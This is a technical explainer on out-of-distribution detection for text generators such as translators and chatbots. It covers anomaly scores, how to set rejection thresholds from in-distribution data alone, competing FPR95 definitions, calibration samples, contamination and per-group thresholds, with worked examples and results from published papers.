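# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Text Generators: Setting a Threshold from In-Distribution Data Alone

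## The decision: accept or reject an input by its anomaly score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means telling whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the distribution of inputs its builders intend it to handle. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which choose one label from a short fixed list. Text generators, such as translators, summarisers and chatbots, have the same problem, but they return a passage of text instead of a label. They do so even when the input is in the wrong language or on a subject absent from the training data.

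The usual remedy is to compute an anomaly score for each input, which is higher the stranger the input, and to reject every input whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is hard to set because, before launch, the builders typically have plenty of ordinary input but no sample of the strange input that will eventually arrive.

These systems do conditional text generation, meaning they produce an output text that depends on an input text x. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands. At each step, the model takes x and the output tokens so far and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks the next token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats until it picks an end marker. An output of twelve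 tokens therefore comes with twelve probability distributions over the vocabulary, and many anomaly scores are computed from these. Softmax yields a valid distribution for any input, so the loop has no step that rejects an input.

A careless user or an automatic router can mistake Catalan for Spanish and send it to a Spanish-to-English translator, because the two languages are similar. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) shows how such a model translated a few Catalan sentences. It returned "Bon any nou!" (Happy New Year!) unchanged. It turned a complaint that a cola had gone flat into "This tail s'ha esbravat i no tea bon gust", which is half copied and half mistranslated. It translated "Aquell que menteix, robarà" (whoever lies will steal) as "The one who's mindless, he'll steal." The last output is probably the worst for a user, because it is passable English and a reader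 who doesn't know Catalan can't tell that the meaning has changed.

Average translation quality also falls on OOD inputs. Darrin and colleagues measured it with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how far the wording overlaps with a human reference translation. When the language changed, the average was 60.5 on ID sentences and 18.3 on OOD sentences. When the subject changed, for example to medical or parliamentary text, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 46.9 and 43.3, and it may mean little because BLEU scores from different test sets are only roughly comparable. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger failure observed by Ren and colleagues, in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

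### The rule and its two errors

Write a(x) for the anomaly score of input x and γ for the threshold. The decision rule is a function g:

g(x, γ) = 1 (reject x as OOD) if a(x) > γ
g(x, γ) = 0 (accept x) if a(x) ≤ γ

Darrin and colleagues use this rule for text generators, and *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) uses it for text classifiers. Some papers reverse the score. For example, Hofmann and colleagues give normal inputs high scores, and their detector rejects any input that scores below γ. Multiplying the score by −1 converts one version to the other. After rejecting an input, the system might tell the user that it cannot produce an output.

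The rule can go wrong by rejecting an ID input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting an OOD input, which is a miss. Each error has a rate:

false alarm rate = Pr(a(x) > γ, given that x is ID)
miss rate = Pr(a(x) ≤ γ, given that x is OOD)

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Each rate is conditional on whether the input is actually OOD, so neither depends on how common OOD inputs are in the traffic. Raising γ can only lower the false alarm rate and raise the miss rate, so every choice of threshold trades one error against the other.

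To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that twenty Spanish sentences and twenty Catalan sentences have the following invented scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two columns give the error rates when γ equals the score in that row.

| Score | Spanish sentences (ID) | Catalan sentences (OOD) | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
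| 3 | 4 | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 35% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 5% | 75% |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 100% |

Without the Catalan column, we can still calculate the false alarm rates because they depend only on the Spanish scores, and a larger Spanish sample would make them as precise as we like. But we can't calculate the miss rates, however much Spanish text we have, because Spanish scores contain no information about how Catalan sentences will score. Nearly every difficulty in setting a threshold from ID data alone follows from being able to estimate the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

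*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) states the task in the standard way, defining the best detector as the pair of score and threshold that maximises the detection rate while holding the false alarm rate to a target. A team with only ID data can check whether it has met the target, but it cannot measure the detection rate.

With a fixed threshold, the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses can vary widely with the kind of OOD data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested two image detectors with CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs, as the ID data. They set each threshold to reject 5% of the ID images, a false alarm rate of 5%, and kept it fixed while they changed the OOD images. ODIN, a detector based on the classifier's confidence, missed 4.3% of the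 images in one OOD collection, 11.4% in another and 50.9% in a third, which consisted of photographed house numbers. The other detector, SNGP, missed only 5.0% of the house numbers but 14.1% of the collection that ODIN had handled best. The same reasoning applies to text, since the rule uses only the scores.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) provides more limited evidence for language models. It applies an anomaly score to the internal activations of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and uses heavily misspelled text as the OOD input. A threshold half a standard deviation above the mean ID score caught all of the misspelled text but wrongly rejected 29.7% of the clean text. More importantly, the paper reports that the threshold with the highest accuracy across both groups varies with the type and intensity of the shift. Finding that threshold therefore requires both ID and OOD data, and the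 OOD data is not available before launch.

### AUROC compares scores and picks no threshold

Most papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as γ moves across the whole range of scores. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, counting a tie as half.

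AUROC = Pr(a(x_OOD) > a(x_ID)) + ½ Pr(a(x_OOD) = a(x_ID))

The invented table gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of one Catalan and one Spanish sentence. The Catalan sentence has the higher score in 355 pairs and ties in 17, so the AUROC is (355 + 17/2) / 400, or about 0.91. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a score unrelated to the language gives 0.5.

The direction of the inequality is worth checking in any paper. The appendix of Darrin and colleagues reverses it, giving the probability that the ID example has the higher score. Their rule rejects high scores, so by that definition the 0.95 they report for changes of language would describe a terrible detector. The reversal is a slip in the text, since their results make sense only in the usual direction. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) states the inequality correctly for a score that rises with strangeness. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution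 Detection* (2024), gives the ID example the higher score, which is correct for a score that rises with normality.

An AUROC below 0.5 can be a real result rather than a misprint. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) fitted a distance score to language-model features of ID inputs only and tested it on hate-speech data, after matching the two groups for text length. The AUROC was 0.444, so OOD inputs tended to look slightly more normal than ID ones. The features did distinguish the groups, since a linear classifier trained on them with labels for both groups reached 0.644. In the cases Saghir examined, the anomalous group had its centre farther away but was more tightly bunched, which can be enough to reverse the ranking. On spam data, a related score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 once Saghir matched the lengths, which suggests that most of its apparent accuracy came from message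 length. A team without OOD examples could not see any of this, because an AUROC, like a miss rate, requires scores from both groups.

Even a trustworthy AUROC does not determine the threshold γ, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were doubled, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but a threshold of 7 would reject 30% of the Spanish sentences instead of 5%. Choosing γ therefore requires the actual values of the scores.

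Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticize AUROC for ignoring the size of the gap between the two groups' scores. An AUROC of 1 guarantees that at least one threshold separates the groups without error, but the gap may be so narrow that any practical choice of γ will miss it. They propose the area under the threshold curve, which averages the areas under the two error rates plotted against γ, so a narrow gap worsens the result. This measure assumes scores between 0 and 1, changes with rescaling, and, like AUROC, covers every possible threshold. They recommend also reporting the error rates at one fixed γ, the same for every OOD test set. I think this matches what an operator faces, since the live system has one threshold and the operator does not know which kind of strange input is coming.

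### Two meanings of FPR95

To report performance at a single threshold, papers usually give the FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Papers differ on whether the positives are the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution inputs.

Darrin and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives. Their formula finds the threshold γ at which the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then computes the share of ID inputs rejected at that threshold. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* uses the same definition. The result is a false alarm rate, and finding its threshold requires OOD data. The sentence introducing Darrin and colleagues' formula instead describes fixing the false positive rate, which is a different procedure.

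Hofmann and colleagues choose γ so that 95% of unseen ID validation inputs pass. Their FPR95 is the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that also pass. The convention goes back at least to the paper that introduced ODIN, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it.

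The two versions of FPR95 differ widely on the invented table, although the scores and the AUROC are the same. The highest threshold that catches 95% of the Catalan sentences (19 of 20) is 4. It also rejects 4 of the 20 Spanish sentences, so the FPR95 in the sense of Darrin and colleagues is 20%. The lowest threshold that accepts 95% of the Spanish sentences (19 of 20) is 7. It also accepts 11 of the 20 Catalan sentences, so the FPR95 in the sense of Hofmann and colleagues is 55%.

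If each of the twenty Catalan sentences is replaced with one from a dialect closer to Spanish that scores two points lower, γ must drop from 4 to 2 to catch 19 of them, and false alarms rise from 20% to 50%. The threshold that accepts 95% of the Spanish sentences stays at 7, because no Spanish score has changed, but it now also accepts 18 of the 20 dialect sentences (90%). An operator with only Spanish data could set that threshold in both cases but would see no difference between them.

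Published figures need the same care. Darrin and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.41 for one of their scores when the Spanish-to-English model receives Catalan. By their definition, a threshold that catches 95% of the Catalan also rejects 41% of the Spanish. The FPR95 is 0.27 for Portuguese and 0.00 for French news, but each of the three figures has its own threshold, and a working translation system could use only one.

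Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions of FPR95 without saying so. Their paper labels the versions FPR95_OOD and FPR95_ID, after the class that counts as positive, but these labels are not in general use. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that pass for ID, which are misses, but then describes it as a tendency towards "false alarms".

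Only the definition that Hofmann and colleagues use starts from a threshold that an operator could set without OOD data, though computing the result still requires OOD test sets. Hofmann and colleagues report results for an English-to-French translator, with their method scoring the input text. The detector accepts 21.9% of sentences about information technology, 61.6% of medical sentences and 89.2% of legal ones. It accepts 95.1% of sentences in a test set of news from 2014, so it rejects them about as often as it rejects ID sentences.

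## Deciding what counts as in-distribution and collecting the calibration sample

A false alarm rate depends on the ordinary inputs used to measure it. If a team sets the threshold γ so that 5% of a set of parliamentary speeches score above it, the 5% holds for similar speeches, but the same γ may reject far more of the chat messages that customers send. The team therefore has to decide which inputs count as ordinary and collect a separate calibration sample of them before computing γ.

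### Training set, fine-tuning set or accepted traffic

The reference could be the data that trained the model, the smaller set that fine-tuned it (adapted it to a particular job after general training), or the traffic that the application is meant to accept. Most research uses the training data. Hofmann and colleagues write p_ID(x) for the probability density of the training inputs and call an input OOD when it falls below a small cut-off ε:

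OOD inputs = {x : p_ID(x) < ε}

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also defines OOD inputs by their difference from the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes OOD inputs, which come from a different distribution, from outliers, which may be rare members of the same one. For example, a Spanish sentence full of legal Latin may have a very low density although it comes from the same source as the other sentences. Rejecting it is correct if OOD is defined by density, but a false alarm if it is defined by origin. Origin is easier to use when collecting a sample, because a team can often check where a sentence came from but can't observe its density.

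For a bilingual translator, it is fairly clear what counts as in-distribution. Darrin and colleagues used translators from the Helsinki collection, each specialised in one language pair and released with its training set. Catalan is OOD for the Spanish-to-English model because that model is meant to translate Spanish. They considered it risky to define an OOD language for a multilingual model, and they ran into problems when they tried.

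Darrin and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-following model from 2022 whose developers did not deliberately train it on German. They had it translate sentences into English, with German as the OOD language. One of their scores, which needs no reference sample, uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution. Its AUROC was only 0.58. A version that compares the input with stored ID examples reached 0.71, but a threshold that caught 95% of the German would also have rejected about 80% of the ID sentences. With the bilingual translators, the same two scores had averaged 0.95 and 0.88 on changes of language.

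German may also have been a poor choice of unseen language. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, the paper that introduced BLOOMZ, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn that it is hard to label any language as strictly unseen at this scale. They searched the pretraining data and found small amounts of languages that nobody had meant to include. Thai made up 0.006% of what they found, but the same share of the whole corpus would be about 20 million tokens. The corpus probably contains some German too, so part of the weak result may come from labeling familiar inputs as OOD.

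The other attempt used No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation model that covers about 200 languages, which leaves few to serve as OOD. Users declare the source language with a special token, and Darrin and colleagues supplied text in a different language from the one declared. The likelihood, meaning the probability the model gives its own output, worked best, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for their Rényi score. They concluded that the inputs were not really OOD, since NLLB could handle the language and only the declaration was wrong.

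Both models date from 2022, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. Finding an unseen language has probably become harder, because training sets are larger and developers often don't disclose them. Some recent work tries other ways to find unseen data. *At the Edge of Understanding* includes a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos, so misspelled words are almost certainly OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, measures how much a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of those models. Applying this conclusion to a closed model requires assuming that its training data are similar, which outsiders can't check.

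Other recent papers use a different reference. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning means rethinking the term "in-distribution", and they use the fine-tuning set as the reference. One of their examples is MetaMath, a version of the language model Llama 2 fine-tuned for maths problems. Asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided 30 states by 50 and ended with "The answer is: 30". Llama 2's general training data almost certainly covered power plants, so the question is in-distribution for the base model but OOD for the maths version.

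*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defines ID as the prompts a chatbot should accept, rather than the chatbot's training data. The paper's sample has about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. Toxic requests, attacks and off-topic questions count as OOD, even if such text was common in the training data. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), on detecting machine-written text, treats that text as ID and human writing as OOD, because machine output varies less and is easier to cover with a sample.

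For a translation service, accepted traffic is usually the best reference, because a false alarm does harm only if the service should have handled the input. The operator might define in-distribution text as "Spanish from any country, on everyday or commercial subjects". The business then decides whether to include medical text, and if it does, the calibration sample must include some too. The definition should also cover the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a language model's task rules, prompt style, tools or safety policy can change, and that a detector that scores only the input text will miss the change if the text stays the same.

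### Keeping the calibration sample separate

Scores tend to be too low on the inputs used to fit them. The reference-based score of Darrin and colleagues is an extreme case. It is the smallest divergence between an input and any stored example, so an input already in the reference set matches itself and scores zero. A threshold set on those scores would be zero, and the detector would reject practically every new sentence. Ganguly and colleagues, who also compare inputs with their nearest neighbours, split the reference set in half to avoid this bias.

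The effect is smaller but still serious for the Mahalanobis distance, a common score that measures how far an input's vector of features lies from the average reference vector, allowing for how much the features vary and move together. Suppose there are n reference sentences, each represented by d normally distributed features. The squared distance then has these averages:

for a sentence in the reference set: d(n − 1)/n
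for a new sentence from the same source: about dn/(n − d − 2)

With 512 features, a threshold that accepts 95% of the reference sentences gives the following calculated results.

| Reference sentences | Average squared distance, reference | Average squared distance, new | New ID sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 512 | 689 | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 512 | 540 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 512 | 515 | 6% |

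The intended rate is 5% in every row. Real features are not exactly normal, so the numbers would differ in practice, but a team that looked only at its reference sentences would see 5% each time.

The remedy is to split the ID data, fit the score on one part and set γ on the other. The finite-sample guarantee for the threshold also depends on such a split. The calibration part must also be absent from the translator's training data, because a model is often more confident on sentences it was trained on. This makes public test sets risky. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) notes that BLOOMZ's training data included FLORES, a standard translation benchmark, so calibrating a BLOOMZ detector on FLORES would reuse training data. Near-copies cause a milder form of this problem. If a company's emails all end with the same paragraph, splitting by sentence puts that paragraph on both sides. Splitting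 by document or customer is safer.

When ID data are scarce, splitting them can leave too few inputs for fitting the score or for calibration. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) studies ways to use every input for calibration. In the leave-one-out version, the team fits the score on all inputs except one, scores that one, and repeats this for each input. The cross-conformal version leaves out a larger block each time, so it needs fewer fits. These methods are practical for a score that is quick to fit, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which Darrin and colleagues fitted in 40 seconds. If the translator was trained on some of the same sentences, these methods can't remove the effect of that training unless the translator is also retrained each time.

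### Strange inputs already in the sample

If a Spanish translator has been running for a year, its logs probably contain some Catalan. Catalan inputs tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. Suppose Spanish scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Catalan scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The table shows what happens when 2% of a large calibration sample is Catalan.

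| Share of sample accepted | γ, clean → contaminated | False alarm rate, clean → contaminated | Detection rate, clean → contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 → 0.90 | 20% → 18.4% | 98% → 98% |
| 95% | 1.64 → 1.84 | 5% → 3.3% | 91% → 88% |
| 99% | 2.33 → 3.11 | 1% → 0.1% | 75% → 45% |

The 95% cut-off moves only a little. At 99%, the Catalan sentences take up most of the top 1% of the sample, and the detector misses more than half of later Catalan instead of a quarter. Darrin and colleagues chose to let at least 80% of ID inputs pass, reasoning that even carefully prepared datasets may contain many outliers. The first row supports this choice as protection against contamination, but the detector then rejects nearly a fifth of legitimate inputs.

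Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a formula for the effect. Let α be the intended false alarm rate, n₀ the number of genuine ID inputs in the calibration sample and n₁ the number of outliers. Let F be the share of those outliers expected to score at or below the cut-off. Then:

actual false alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F)

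In the 95% row of the table, α is 0.05, n₁/n₀ is about 0.02 and F is 0.12, which gives the 3.3% shown. The formula also covers outliers with unusually low scores, which lower the threshold and raise the false alarm rate. But F can't exceed 1, so the rise can't exceed αn₁/(n₀ + 1), which is a tenth of a percentage point in this example. Outliers with high scores do more harm because they raise the threshold and reduce detection.

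Deleting the highest-scoring inputs also removes some genuine Spanish. If the team in the example deletes the top 2% and then resets the 99% cut-off, the false alarm rate is about 1.4% instead of 1%. Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which a person checks the highest-scoring inputs and removes only the confirmed outliers. For the translator, this means reading perhaps the top 50 sentences, deleting the Catalan and keeping the unusual Spanish. The checker needs the written definition of ID to decide whether a Spanish medical leaflet stays.

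The test on images used ordinary photographs as the in-distribution data, six kinds of outlier and an intended false alarm rate of 1%. The detection column shows results relative to those from the uncleaned sample.

| Calibration sample | False alarm rate, 1% outliers | False alarm rate, 3% outliers | False alarm rate, 5% outliers | Relative detection, 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
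| Highest scores deleted | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Top 50 checked by a person | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Deleting suspected outliers without checking them has the highest detection rate only because it exceeds the false alarm limit. Checking 50 inputs gives most of the gain of a perfectly clean sample and stays within the limit. Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern in three tabular datasets but did not test text. Checking depends on the score ranking outliers near the top. If Catalan scores like ordinary Spanish, the person reading the top 50 sentences will rarely see it.

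### One threshold or several

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate over all traffic can have very different rates on different kinds of text. Length is a common cause. Many scores for text generators, including several that Darrin and colleagues tested, are averages over the output tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. Suppose that token scores for ordinary Spanish are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a 4-token output and 0.2 for a 25-token output. If half the traffic is of each length, a threshold of 0.64 rejects 5% of texts overall, but 10% of the short ones and fewer than 0.1% of the long ones.

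Separate thresholds of 0.82 for short texts and 0.33 for long ones would reject 5% of each. They would also improve detection for long texts, since a 25-token output from Catalan with an average score of 0.5 passes the shared threshold but not the one for long texts. A shared threshold can also reject some subjects or national varieties more often than others. If most of the calibration sample comes from Spain, the threshold may reject a disproportionate share of Argentine Spanish, and the overall rejection rate will not show this.

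Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, trained only on English text, varies in performance by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. They say this reduces the need to calibrate for each language. Their main tests compare harmful prompts from each benchmark with harmless prompts from one held-out collection. These tests are weak evidence for dropping separate thresholds, because measuring the false alarm rate in Portuguese, for example, requires harmless Portuguese prompts.

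Setting a separate threshold for each group takes much more data. The test ranks a new input's strangeness against that of n clean calibration inputs, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) notes that the resulting p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Each group therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs for a 5% false alarm rate and 99 for a 1% rate. In the image tests of Bashari and colleagues, calibrating on only 50 randomly chosen inputs led to no detections at the 1% target, since 1/51 is almost 2%.

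These minimums still leave the threshold imprecise. When the target is 5%, the actual false alarm rate typically differs from it by about 2 percentage points with 100 calibration inputs and 0.7 points with 1,000. Splitting the data by three length bands, four subjects and five national varieties makes 60 groups, which would require 60,000 sentences at 1,000 each. Collecting 1,000 sentences from a group that makes up 1% of traffic would take about 100,000 logged sentences. Most teams will have to use a few broad groups, starting with length because it is easy to measure and often affects the score.

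The system must also assign each input to a group before testing whether the input is OOD. If one group consists of texts with unusual spelling, Catalan texts will usually fall into it, and the group's threshold will be high because its ordinary members already have high scores. Grouping by length or by the customer's account settings is safer, because these depend less on how strange the text looks.

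## Computing the anomaly score

The choice of anomaly score a(x) depends on which model outputs and internal values the detector can access. If a service returns only each output token and its probability, the detector can compute only the simplest scores. Other scores require the full probability distribution over the vocabulary at each step, the logits, or the model's internal activations. All the scores below can be computed from a trained model without changing it.

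### Scores from the output probabilities

Write L for the number of output tokens, y_t for the token at step t, p_t for the model's probability distribution at that step, and K for the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Logarithms are natural. The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the output:

a_NLL(x) = −(1/L) Σ_t log p_t(y_t)

If a translator gives its two output tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the score is (0.105 + 0.693)/2, or about 0.40. Many papers use perplexity, which is the exponential of the score and ranks inputs in the same order.

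Without division by L, a long, confident translation can get a higher anomaly score than a short, doubtful one. The negative log-probabilities of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each add up to 4.5, while those of three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to 2.1. Darrin and colleagues print the formula with the division in one place and without it in another.

The score is meant to rise when the model is uncertain, but a model can assign high probability to a bad output. Once a summariser has begun the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted", the remaining tokens are probably easy to predict, so the score may be low even if the sentence fits the article poorly. Ordinary inputs can also score high, because a news article has many acceptable summaries and the model divides its probability among them. Hofmann and colleagues use this spread, known as aleatoric uncertainty,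 to explain why perplexity did better in their translation tests than in their summarisation tests, since a source sentence leaves a translator less choice.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) comes from work on classifiers. It takes the highest probability at each step, whichever token the program picks, and averages it. Since it rises with confidence, the anomaly score is one minus the average:

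a_MSP(x) = 1 − (1/L) Σ_t max_i p_t(i)

When the model always picks the most likely token, MSP and the negative log-likelihood use the same probabilities. They differ because the negative log-likelihood takes the logarithm of each probability, which gives a single very unlikely token much more weight. Both scores ignore how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

Energy uses the logits, the numbers f_t(i) that the model computes for each token before the softmax. With a temperature T, a setting that divides the logits, it is:

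a_E(x) = −(T/L) Σ_t log Σ_i exp(f_t(i)/T)

The energy is high when the logits are low overall, as they may be when no token fits well. Softmax discards this overall level. Adding 3 to every logit lowers the energy by 3 but leaves every probability the same, so probabilities alone don't determine the energy. This is also a weakness of the score, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits.

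Darrin and colleagues propose a score that uses the whole distribution. It measures how far each p_t lies from the uniform distribution u, which gives every token a probability of 1/K. The Rényi divergence between distributions p and q is:

D_α(p‖q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ_i p(i)^α q(i)^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much the unlikely tokens count, with lower values giving them more weight. At α = 0.5, the divergence from the uniform distribution simplifies to:

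D_0.5(p‖u) = log K − 2 log Σ_i √p(i)

It is zero when p is uniform and reaches log K when one token has all the probability. It therefore measures confidence, and an anomaly score needs a minus sign:

a_Rényi(x) = −(1/L) Σ_t D_α(p_t‖u)

The anomaly score can be computed by hand for a vocabulary of four words. Suppose a translator writes two words for a Spanish sentence and two for a Catalan one, with these invented probabilities.

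| Input and step | cats | dogs | sleep | run | Sum of square roots | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, step 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.446 |
| Spanish, step 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 0.446 |
| Catalan, step 1 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.211 |
| Catalan, step 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the first row, the square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. The divergence is log 4 − 2 log 1.6 = 1.386 − 0.940 = 0.446. Averaging over the two steps gives 0.446 for the Spanish sentence and 0.105 for the Catalan one. Changing the sign gives scores of −0.446 and −0.105, so the Catalan sentence is more anomalous, and a threshold of −0.2 would reject it and accept the Spanish one.

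The advantage over MSP is clearer with a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, MSP is the same regardless of how the remaining 0.1 is distributed. But the divergence at α = 0.5 is 10.3 if one other token has all of the remaining 0.1, and only 2.3 if it is spread evenly over all the other tokens.

Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box because the detector reads no internal states, but it still needs the probability of every token because the score is sensitive to the tail of the distribution. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens leaves out most of the information that separates the two cases.

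### Comparing an output with stored in-distribution outputs

The uniform distribution is an arbitrary point of comparison. If the team has a reference set of ID inputs, it can compare a new output with the model's outputs on those inputs. The reference-based version of the Rényi score has three steps:

1. Before launch, run the model on every reference input r and average the token distributions over the output. This gives one stored distribution p̄(r) for each input.
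2. For a new input x, generate the output and average its token distributions in the same way to get p̄(x).
3. Compute the divergence from every stored distribution to p̄(x), and use the smallest as the score.

a*(x) = min_r D_α(p̄(r)‖p̄(x))

The score is higher for more unusual sentences, so its sign doesn't need to change. In the four-word example, the Spanish sentence has the average (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) and the Catalan one has (0.37, 0.25, 0.25, 0.13). Suppose the reference set contains the Spanish average and the average from a sentence about dogs running, (0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45). At α = 0.5, the Catalan sentence has a divergence of 0.133 from the first and 0.385 from the second, so its score is the smaller of the two, 0.133. A new Spanish sentence with the average (0.40, 0.10, 0.40, 0.10) scores only 0.020.

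This version also identifies the nearest reference sentence. In one example from Darrin and colleagues, the model copied the Catalan for "Last night we worked until 10 p.m." without translating it. The nearest reference was an unrelated Spanish idiom, "Dar gato por liebre", and the score was 1.23. In another example, the model partly translated "Austràlia no és Àustria" as "Austràlia is not Austria". The nearest reference was "La vida no es fácil" (life is not easy), which has the same structure, and the score was 0.82. Darrin and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about 1,200 reference inputs. The comparison took 90 milliseconds per input, while the divergence from uniform took 2.

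Averaging word probabilities across steps loses information. If a model is certain of "cats" at one step and certain of "sleep" at the next, the average gives each word a probability of one half. A model that gives each word a probability of one half at both steps has the same average, so the two models get the same score even though only the first is certain at each step.

### Results for changes of language, subject and conversation

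Darrin and colleagues tested these scores on three kinds of shift. For language shifts, they gave bilingual translators one of six unfamiliar languages or sources, such as Catalan for a Spanish model and Afrikaans for a Dutch one. For domain shifts, they gave Spanish and German translators medical and parliamentary text. For dialogue shifts, they fine-tuned DialoGPT, a chat model, on goal-oriented conversations, then gave it telephone calls, meetings, small talk and scripted scenes. Most test sets had 3,000 examples. The table gives average AUROCs.

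| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| MSP | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rényi divergence from nearest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The Mahalanobis distance in the last row uses internal vectors, and its language figure of 0.92 looks wrong. The paper's appendix gives its AUROC for each of the six language tests, and these range from 0.71 to 0.93 with an average of 0.81. For the other rows, the averages calculated from the appendix are within about 0.01 of those in the table. The Rényi score's lead on changes of language is therefore probably larger than the summary suggests.

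The averages also mix easy and hard languages. French is easy to tell from Spanish, and several scores reach 0.97 or more on it. The scores differ much more on Catalan, where the Rényi divergence from uniform reaches 0.91, energy 0.77, the negative log-likelihood 0.75, MSP 0.73 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.71. The reference-based Rényi score drops from 1.00 on French to 0.70 on Catalan. On Portuguese, the two Rényi scores reach 0.95 and 0.78.

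The divergence from uniform would be the best choice for the Spanish translator against related languages, and it doesn't need a reference set, but the reference-based version did better for a chatbot. The divergence from uniform may also lose its lead on translation with other models. When a large Facebook model built to translate Russian received German instead, the divergence from uniform scored only 0.72, and the negative log-likelihood scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

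Other work also finds that the best score depends on the shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared a classifier's confidence with the likelihood of the input text under a language model, using 14 pairs of English language-understanding datasets. The likelihood did better on background shifts, where the style or genre changes, but the two approaches behaved differently on semantic shifts, where the content is new. These tests didn't involve text generators, but they suggest that a team should write down which shifts it is most worried about before choosing a score, since ID data can't determine which score to use.

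### Distances between the model's internal vectors

A team that runs its own model can use embeddings, the vectors that the model computes for each token. Many translation and summarisation models produce embeddings in both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the encoder's final-layer vectors over the input tokens to get one vector z for the whole input. They do the same with the decoder's vectors for the output.

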